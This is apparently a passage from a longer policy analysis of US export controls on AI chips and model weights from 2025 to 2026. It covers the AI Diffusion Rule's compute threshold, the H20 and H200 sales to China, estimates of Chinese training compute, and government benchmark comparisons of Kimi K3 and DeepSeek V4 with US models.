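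Open-weight releases from China could have loosened the American control on closed models. Suppose an American company has a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and in January 2025 it needs a licence to send the weights abroad. A year later, a Chinese company publishes a much stronger open-weight model, and US officials estimate that matching it would take 2 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to that figure, and the American model falls below it. The company then no longer needs a licence under entry 4E091 to send the weights to any country, including China, although controls on military users still apply.

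For the change to apply, an exporter would have needed guidance from BIS, a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or a ruling in its own case.

The formula also had odd effects because the entry compares numbers of training operations, while the rule's introduction describes the exclusion as being for closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one. If the American company had used secret methods to get more ability out of its 1.2 × 10^26 operations, its model might have been better than the Chinese one and still have dropped out of the control. An inefficiently trained model with 3 × 10^26 operations would have stayed under control even if it was worse than both.

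Because E depended on the most efficient published methods, an open-weight model could be very good without raising the threshold at all. DeepSeek had matched or beaten Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and had published its methods. Anyone estimating E in January 2025 would have had to take those methods into account, and would probably have arrived at a figure far below 10^26. Chinese developers who used a few chips efficiently and published their methods would have raised the threshold very little, and less than a company that released the weights of an enormous model, particularly if that company kept its methods secret. The threshold could not easily come down again, because BIS specified that later improvements in methods should not reduce it.

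If xAI had published Grok 3's weights in February 2025, it would have been the first open-weight model known to exceed 10^26 operations and an obvious candidate to raise the threshold. Musk did not confirm until February 2026 that xAI would publish them, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Grok 3* page still lists the model as closed. By then its release would have made no difference to the threshold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models of early 2026 only about four months behind the best closed ones, so several would already have overtaken Grok 3.

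### Three groups of countries

The rule's chip controls sorted countries into three tiers by how much the US government trusted them to keep chips and models from reaching China.

Companies in the first group, the 18 partners, could buy advanced chips without a licence once they certified that they would follow the rules. The third group, China and the other arms-embargoed countries, received no quota, and BIS continued to review applications for advanced chips under a presumption of denial. Chinese companies could still buy chips that fell outside the controls, such as the H20.

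All other countries were in the middle group, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there had three ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** Any buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s.
- **Country quotas.** BIS would presume approval of licences until a country had received 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its quota doubled.
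- **Validated companies.** A company that passed a security review by four US departments received its own allowance in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027.

Small orders and validated companies' allowances did not count towards the country quota. Chinese companies could not use any of these routes, even through a subsidiary in one of the middle countries.

The last column of this table shows the training compute a buyer would get from each allowance by running all the chips in one cluster for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation.

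| Allowance in the middle group | TPP (millions) | H100-equivalents | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Country quota to the end of 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Validated company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Validated company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Validated company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 1 × 10^27 |

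A single year's small orders would have been enough to train another DeepSeek-V3. A country's whole quota, if installed in one cluster, could have performed more than 10^26 operations, though in practice many buyers would have had to share the quota.

BIS intended the validated companies' allowances to match clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" those needed for the most advanced models. It described the country quotas more loosely, as meant to let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". This was close to an official policy of accepting second-tier models, but it applied to friendly and neutral countries.

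The gap would probably have grown beyond a year. The allowance for a validated company was to rise 2.7 times during 2026 and then by less than a fifth for 2027. If frontier training compute kept growing 4.2 times a year, McGuire's figure, companies in the middle group would have fallen further behind each year unless BIS raised the allowance.

Chinese companies came closest to a second-tier allowance through a condition on renting chips. Buyers in the favoured countries who received chips without a licence had to promise not to rent them to companies from outside those countries for training models covered by 4E091, but they could still rent them out for training smaller models. A Chinese company might therefore have been able to rent H100s in Japan to train a closed model with 5 × 10^25 operations, but not one with 2 × 10^26.

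On paper, it could also have trained the larger model if it published the weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), casts doubt on whether this would have worked for companies in the middle group. A customer cannot prove before training that it will publish the result, so a cautious cloud provider would probably turn the customer away. The same difficulty would apply to Chinese companies.

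### Objections and replies

Companies that had planned data centres in middle-group countries objected most strongly. Oracle intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. An American company could build abroad on a large scale without separate licences only if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. CSIS thought Oracle's plans would probably exceed the 7 percent limit, and reports that an Oracle executive published a series of increasingly sharp blog posts about the rule between December 2024 and February 2025.

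Allied governments objected instead to how the rule classified them. Poland and the Baltic states had supported US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet they were in the same group as Yemen. According to eNCA's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips*, several governments said the rule shut them out of technology they needed to develop AI. CSIS warned that such countries would resent being deliberately held a generation behind. It said they might build their own chips or adopt Chinese open-weight models, and the United States would gradually lose influence over both.

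Because the quotas were set in TPP, they allowed the same computing power whichever chips were used. They would shrink only relative to the computing power of companies outside the quotas, which would keep adding more. CSIS therefore overstated the problem when it also argued that the quotas would shrink because 50,000 H100s were equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's coming GB300 chips.

Defenders of the rule pointed out that it affected few countries in practice. More than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and the favoured countries. Some buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia even gained, because they had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip and could now order small numbers without one. China also could not quickly take over the market. CSIS cites a projection that by the end of 2025 China would have made 1.8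 million of Huawei's leading AI chips, while American companies would have installed 14.3 million chips in the United States alone, most of them considerably faster.

The main reply was that the old rules had gaps. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips could be sent without a licence. ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027 in Malaysia, the country CSIS expected to lose most. Quotas would have limited how many chips such data centres could hold, whoever rented them. This seems to me the strongest argument for the rule, but it supports limits on chips and rentals more than a control on weights.

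DeepSeek-R1 then weakened the case for the compute threshold. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes US policy as swinging from "extreme confidence" to self-doubt in the week between the rule and R1's release. R1 was close to o1 in reasoning, yet its base model had taken about 3 percent of the 10^26 operations at which BIS expected serious danger to begin. R1 was also exempt, whatever its size, because it was an open-weight model. Its release showed that the threshold was a poor guide to how capable a Chinese model could be, but not that the control would fail at its purpose of keeping American weights from leaking.

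### The decision not to enforce the rule

CSIS had thought it more likely than not that the Trump administration would keep and expand the rule. But on 13 May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials to ignore it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule for imposing burdensome requirements on American companies and damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The announcement did not discuss whether 10^26 was the right threshold, or whether export law should have one for models at all.

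BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but the repeal did not come until November 2026. The older chip controls stayed in force, as an article in the National Law Review noted, so the decision changed little for Chinese chip buyers.

### The statement on training models for Chinese parties

On the same day BIS published new guidance on companies that train models for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that a licence might be necessary in three situations:

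- someone exports advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country;
- a cloud provider or other company that already has such chips turns them over to that use;
- an American provides support or services for such training.

In each case the exporter, provider or American must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Export law defines "knowledge" broadly, and companies may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on its blacklist, the Entity List, for supporting such training even if they had broken no rule.

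The statement sets no minimum model size and gives no number of operations, parameters or chips. A footnote says that training involves "large quantities of data", but only as part of a general description of how training works. The National Law Review summarised the policy as covering "large AI models", a limit that is not in the statement.

In the guidance published alongside it, BIS advised exporters to look more closely at data centres able to supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power some 7,000 of them. In 90 days they could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what training GPT-4 took. Exceeding 10 megawatts was only a warning sign, though,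 and did not by itself mean that a data centre needed a licence.

In effect, BIS had replaced a test based on training compute with one based on the model's purpose. Under the statement, a cloud provider could need a licence if it knowingly helped a Chinese weapons laboratory train even a small model. It might not need one to rent out 100,000 H100s for a Chinese company's frontier chatbot, provided it had no reason to suspect a military use.

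*Trade Compliance Flash*, published by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, called the new policy "potentially broader" than the weight controls. It put cloud providers on notice that Chinese customers might be training models for military intelligence, so BIS could later argue that a provider had known about such training. A cautious provider might therefore have refused all Chinese customers, whatever the size of their models, while a less cautious one could have accepted a customer training a frontier model and asked only about the model's purpose.

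## July 2025 to autumn 2026: the argument for selling China older chips

In spring 2025, while BIS was giving up its threshold for models, the government tightened the limits on chips. In April it told Nvidia that the H20, which the October 2023 limits had allowed, now needed a licence, as did any other chip with the same memory bandwidth or link speed. By July the Trump administration had changed its mind, and its officials began to argue openly that China should have American chips, as long as they were not the best ones.

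### The "fourth best" chip

Nvidia announced on 14 July that it expected to get licences and would soon resume H20 sales. The next day Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips. "The fourth one down, we want to keep China using it", he said, according to the business news site Quartz. He also wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build", so that Chinese companies would keep buying.

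Those are two different standards. The fourth-best American chip gets faster each time Nvidia releases a faster one, whether or not Chinese chipmakers have improved. Staying one step ahead depends on what Huawei and its Chinese rivals can make, which could change more slowly. In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) argued for a version of the second standard. It wanted the United States to sell China only chips marginally better than the best China could make in commercial quantities, and to limit China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's.

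Rhodium Group described the H20 decision as a return to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. Rhodium left open whether the decision was a lasting change of policy or a one-off bargain.

The government began issuing licences in July, but Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter, according to Fortune (2025). In August the administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. The plan was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

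### The B30A and the H200

Nvidia was already planning a successor for the Chinese market, the B30A, based on Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. The B30A was to have one large piece of silicon instead of the two in Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, which would have made it about half as fast. Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to pay up to $24,000 for each B30A, according to a Reuters report cited in Zafar's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*.

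The B30A would have had half the performance of the full chip. Based on Nvidia's figures for the full chip, the B30A's TPP would have been nearly 30,000, about twelve times the H20's. The House Select Committee on the CCP gave a 50 percent cut from the leading edge as an example of how not to set a limit. The administration did not approve the B30A.

In December 2025 President Trump instead cleared sales of the H200 to China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Hopper. It has the same processing speed as the H100, which the government had kept from China since 2022, and is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

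The rejected B30A and the approved H200 differed less than their generations suggest. Much of the B30A's TPP came from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly for inference. At 16 bits, the usual format for training, it would have been only slightly faster than the H200. The administration could say that it was keeping Blackwell chips from China, although the H200 would have been nearly as useful for training a large model.

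### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 and the MI325X's about 20,900, so BIS set the limit just above the AMD chip. It considers applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets a long list of conditions:

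- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may be no more than 50 percent of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and the buyer must have procedures to stop such users from reaching them over a network.
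- The exporter must tell BIS which companies from China and seven other countries will rent the chips, and describe the physical security at the data centre.
- An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from every shipment in the United States and confirm the chips' specifications.

The 50 percent cap can allow very large sales of a popular chip because it counts every unit shipped in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had bought two million H200s, Chinese companies could buy one million. Each product also has its own cap, so sales of AMD's chips would not reduce the number of H200s that China could buy. The House Select Committee on the CCP's proposal would instead have limited China's total computing power.

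The cap does rule out chips made only for China, because a product's allowance is half its American sales. Even a B30A slowed to meet the speed limit would have failed this condition unless Nvidia had also sold it in the United States.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a company ships the chips directly from another country, or when a Chinese company wants them for a data centre outside China. Alibaba would therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Malaysia. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and it pays a 25 percent tariff when they enter. This import tax gives the government a share of the sale and avoids the difficulty with the 15 percent plan.

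None of the rule's conditions depends on the size of the model a buyer trains. A Chinese company with H200s may use them to train a small chatbot or a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS does not ask which. The rule restricts only what happens to the model afterwards. A buyer or user of the chips that runs a cloud service must promise not to pass on weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It must also not give military users access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips.

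Read literally, the promise about weights would prevent a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on H200s, because the company could not list everyone who might download the model. But the rule does not mention open-weight models, and BIS may not have intended this effect.

BIS said the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Sullivan had wanted the United States to have the largest possible lead, but a much smaller one would satisfy BIS's wording.

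Many members of Congress disliked the rule. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a House hearing that week where lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that more American chips would help it. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China would probably win the AI arms race. A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block such exports. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that the bill also included a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China.

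### The arguments for selling, and the replies

Lutnick argued mainly that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software written for them. Programs written for Nvidia's chips, such as Tencent's code for Hunyuan-Large, do not run on Huawei's without changes. As Chinese developers write more of this code, it becomes harder for them to leave the American stack, and the United States gains more leverage from being able to cut off their access.

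Rhodium Group replied that the plan needed Beijing's cooperation in keeping China dependent on the United States, a dependence Beijing had resolved to end. A threat to cut off chip supplies also has a limited effect on models, because Chinese companies would keep the chips they had and the models they had already trained.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, put more weight on competition with Huawei. He agreed that the United States should not sell its latest chips to China, but he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said American companies should take market share from Huawei, as Lowe reports in *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). Losing sales would leave Huawei with less money to improve its products and fewer customers to find faults in them.

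The argument for selling China older chips works only if a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip buys one fewer from Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, Nvidia's chips add to China's total. Beijing can also protect Huawei by telling companies what to buy. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP objected in July 2025 that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. But Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated about five times as high as the H20 on total processing performance (TPP). The H20 does have faster memory, which is an advantage in inference, so calling it obsolete was also misleading.

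Revenue from sales to China can also help fund American companies' development of better chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin (2025) had dismissed the argument in a letter to Lutnick, writing that the H20 decision would hurt the military "just to pad one company's bottom line".

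Nvidia has a large stake in this argument, but it has done well without China. Its revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. It forecast $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre chip sales to China. Chinese revenue might matter to a smaller company, or to Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell, but in 2026 Nvidia was not short of money for research.

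Diplomacy was another reason for the sales. Lutnick said the renewed H20 sales were linked to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025). The H200 decision also followed trade negotiations. Being willing to trade away export controls gives the United States some leverage, but it also gives China a reason to restrict magnets again the next time it wants chips. The United States also cannot get the chips back if China stops supplying magnets a month later.

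A narrower ban may be easier to enforce. BIS has limited staff, and if Chinese companies can buy good chips legally, they have less reason to smuggle them. Licensed buyers, unlike smugglers, also have to tell BIS where the chips are and who rents them. The January rule follows this logic, but the records that Mast released in November 2026 suggest its limits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. If so, smugglers could use the legal trade as well. BIS also had to check the long list of conditions on every application, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve applications faster.

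All these arguments depend on the chips doing little harm, which is plausible if the most capable models pose most of the danger. BIS had reasoned this way when it set its threshold at 10^26 operations. A company a year behind might train a useful chatbot on H200s, but it would not be the first with a model that could, say, find serious flaws in widely used software, so defenders would have some time to prepare.

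Critics gave two answers. The first was that armed forces can use weaker models. Slotkin wrote that every chip sent to China narrowed the gap between the two militaries, and compared the sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. The comparison is exaggerated, since most chips in China serve shoppers and office workers, but the point is sound. A program that picks out vehicles in satellite images does not have to be a frontier model, or even a language model. For such uses, an army's ability to run a model cheaply on a large scale matters more than how advanced the model is.

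The other answer was that older chips can produce frontier models if there are enough of them. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group of national security professionals called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". Whether they were right depends on how many H20s China gets, and the same is true of the H200.

### How many H200s would make a 10^26 run?

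At 40 percent utilisation an H200, like an H100, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The number of chips needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days is therefore:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

It would take about 217,000 H20s. The assumed utilisation is slightly optimistic. DeepSeek achieved 35 percent with V3, and at that rate a company would need about 37,000 H200s.

The table applies the same calculation to quantities that appeared in news reports in 2026.

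| H200s in one cluster | Where the quantity comes from | Days to reach 10^26 | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to each of several companies | 292 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | Reported US limit for some individual companies | 29 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 200,000 | Reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals | 15 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 5 | 2 × 10^27 |

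A single company with all the chips the US allowed it could thus have passed BIS's old threshold in a month. With only 10,000 chips, it would have needed almost ten months and could have done little else with them in that time. Developers also need chips to run experiments and serve their users, so few would put every chip into one training run.

But the frontier had moved well beyond 10^26. If frontier runs kept growing at McGuire's rate after Grok 3, the largest would have reached about 6 × 10^27 operations by November 2026. A company would take about four and a half years to perform that many operations with 100,000 H200s, or about nine months with the whole Hong Kong stock.

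On these assumptions, one company could buy enough H200s to support a strong second-tier model, but only a national effort that pooled the chips would come close to the frontier. This supports the administration's position if the chips stay spread among many companies. It also shows why the House Select Committee on the CCP wanted to limit China's total, because the January rule's limit on chip speed is the same whether China buys ten thousand H200s or a million.

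### What China bought

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government mostly stopped them from buying. After Lutnick's "addicted" remark, which Chinese leaders found insulting, officials told companies to halt H20 orders, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Several companies had also planned to buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to stay outside the American limits. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told them to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders.

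Nvidia never received the large H20 orders it had expected. VectorShift's summary gives H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter to October 2025, less than a thousandth of the $57 billion in total revenue announced in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

The H200 began in much the same way. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, companies applied to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Export law defines military users separately, so a company on that list can still qualify under the January rule.

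The approvals, for Nvidia and AMD chips, date from December 2025 to May 2026. But the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China and called the quantity "trivial".

Beijing then allowed some Nvidia H200 imports. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips that summer, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). China's planning agency decided on each order separately and told companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen could use the chips over a network without importing them. America's export limits also allowed this kind of remote use.

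There was not enough electricity for this to work on a large scale. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts, or perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, and other customers presumably already use most of it.

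On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was far more than the H20 brought in a year earlier, but only about 2 percent of the revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. If the $2.4 billion had covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for an implausibly low $4,000, so Nvidia probably did not record most of the chips stocked in Hong Kong as sales that quarter.

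Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Beijing's limits are one possible reason. BIS had also issued its rule on rented chips the day before, and Nvidia was under pressure in Washington over smuggling.

### Did the sales make China dependent?

The dependence argument was partly right about Chinese companies, which still wanted Nvidia's chips even when their government told them not to buy. According to AsiaOne's report on the Hong Kong stock, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market in late October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules.

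These companies wanted American chips because Chinese chips were scarce or inferior, and because their software already ran on Nvidia's. They had developed this preference over many years, including three years of tightening controls, so the preference is weak evidence that H200 sales created it.

The argument failed because it required Beijing's consent, and for a year the Chinese government largely refused the chips. Lutnick had spoken as if the United States could decide how dependent China would be. The refusal suggests that Beijing took the danger of dependence seriously, and Lutnick probably made dependence harder to achieve by stating on television that it was the aim. Large, steady sales never took place, so their effect on Huawei is unknown.

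When Beijing did admit American chips, it was for training models. Officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for this purpose, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. This is close to the worst division of the market for the United States. Chinese developers get American chips for training, which does most to close the gap between their models and the frontier, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals keep the inference customers, who will need more chips every year as more people use the models.

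## How far second-tier models trailed the frontier in 2026

American developers had far more computing power than Chinese ones in 2026, and they probably used at least twenty times as much to train their largest models. On tests, however, the best Chinese models were only about two to eight months behind, depending on who measured the gap and which tasks they chose.

### National computing power

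Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The Chinese figure covers only chips that mainland customers bought. Chinese companies also rent chips, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many. Chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, and the main American cloud providers hold about 16 million of them. After allowing for what American AI companies rent, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million.

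If Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents, they have roughly one million. Renting might therefore increase China's computing power by as little as two-thirds or multiply it by as much as ten. The upper bound is implausible because Chinese customers would have to occupy more than half of the American clouds' chips. But even at the lower bound, ownership alone is a poor measure of what China can train.

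### The chips behind Chinese models

Based on rough figures, most of the computing power China added in 2024 came from legally imported American chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year, while Chinese customers legally received about a million chips from Nvidia, mostly versions slowed to meet the export limits. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of faster ones, according to Epoch AI.

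Domestic chips have gained ground since then. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent. Both figures appear to be for 2025. According to the same report, Chinese data-centre chips are five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD, so the chip count overstates how much computing power they supply.

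Huawei's share of the Chinese market is growing, but Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its research, that the company will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could drop to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's output could still grow in that time, but Nvidia's would grow much faster.

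Little is public about the computing power used to train individual models. DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3, but Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has not named those it used for Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. According to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, Moonshot has also not disclosed the number of chips, the hours of training or the amount of training text. The article infers that Moonshot had several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, but probably no large installation of Nvidia's newer systems.

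Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Moonshot used an H200 for one of the programming tests it published with K3. This shows that Moonshot had access to at least one H200, whether bought or rented, but not that it trained K3 on H200s.

### The largest training runs

No reliable public figure for training compute seems to exist for the leading 2026 models of either country. For K3, though, the standard formula narrows the range. The model activates about 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the run took:

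6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

With 40 trillion tokens, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Five thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation could finish the smaller run in about two months and the larger one in about five, so both runs are consistent with the guess in the Tencent article about Moonshot's chips. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and it is unlikely to have used that many.

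American training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch's figure for Grok 3, from early 2025, is already 18 to 50 times K3's likely total. Projecting from that figure gives 6 × 10^27 operations for November 2026, several hundred times K3's total. That projection may well be too high, because a run of that size would occupy almost two million H100-equivalents for 90 days, about a tenth of all those sold since 2022.

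On these figures, K3 took about as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. By that measure, Moonshot was more than three years behind the frontier, and K3 was clearly second-tier.

### The government test of Kimi K3

K3 came much closer to the frontier in tests. A week after its release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. This ability particularly worries officials and is hard to judge from a developer's own scores.

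The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model's score depends on how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

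| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network, full attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Most of these figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The 76 percent is an average for several unnamed American models, reported in Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The last row gives the results of the two most successful closed models.

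Full code execution is the most serious result on ExploitBench because it lets an attacker take over the target. K3 achieved it on 0 tasks, compared with 20 at the frontier. That difference is much larger than a lag of a few months would suggest, and it supports the idea that only frontier models have the most dangerous abilities at first.

In the network test, K3 completed the whole attack once. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with decent security would be harder to attack.

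UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the comparison is therefore not with the versions ordinary customers use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone who could use only public versions, K3 might have been more helpful than the American models despite its lower ability.

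### DeepSeek V4 on its own tests and on CAISI's

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, regularly tests Chinese models. NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate them. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was much broader than the K3 assessment, with nine sets of problems in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

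DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's, it performed like GPT-5, a model eight months old at the time. A selection of CAISI's scores shows where the difference lay:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% |
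| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 71% |

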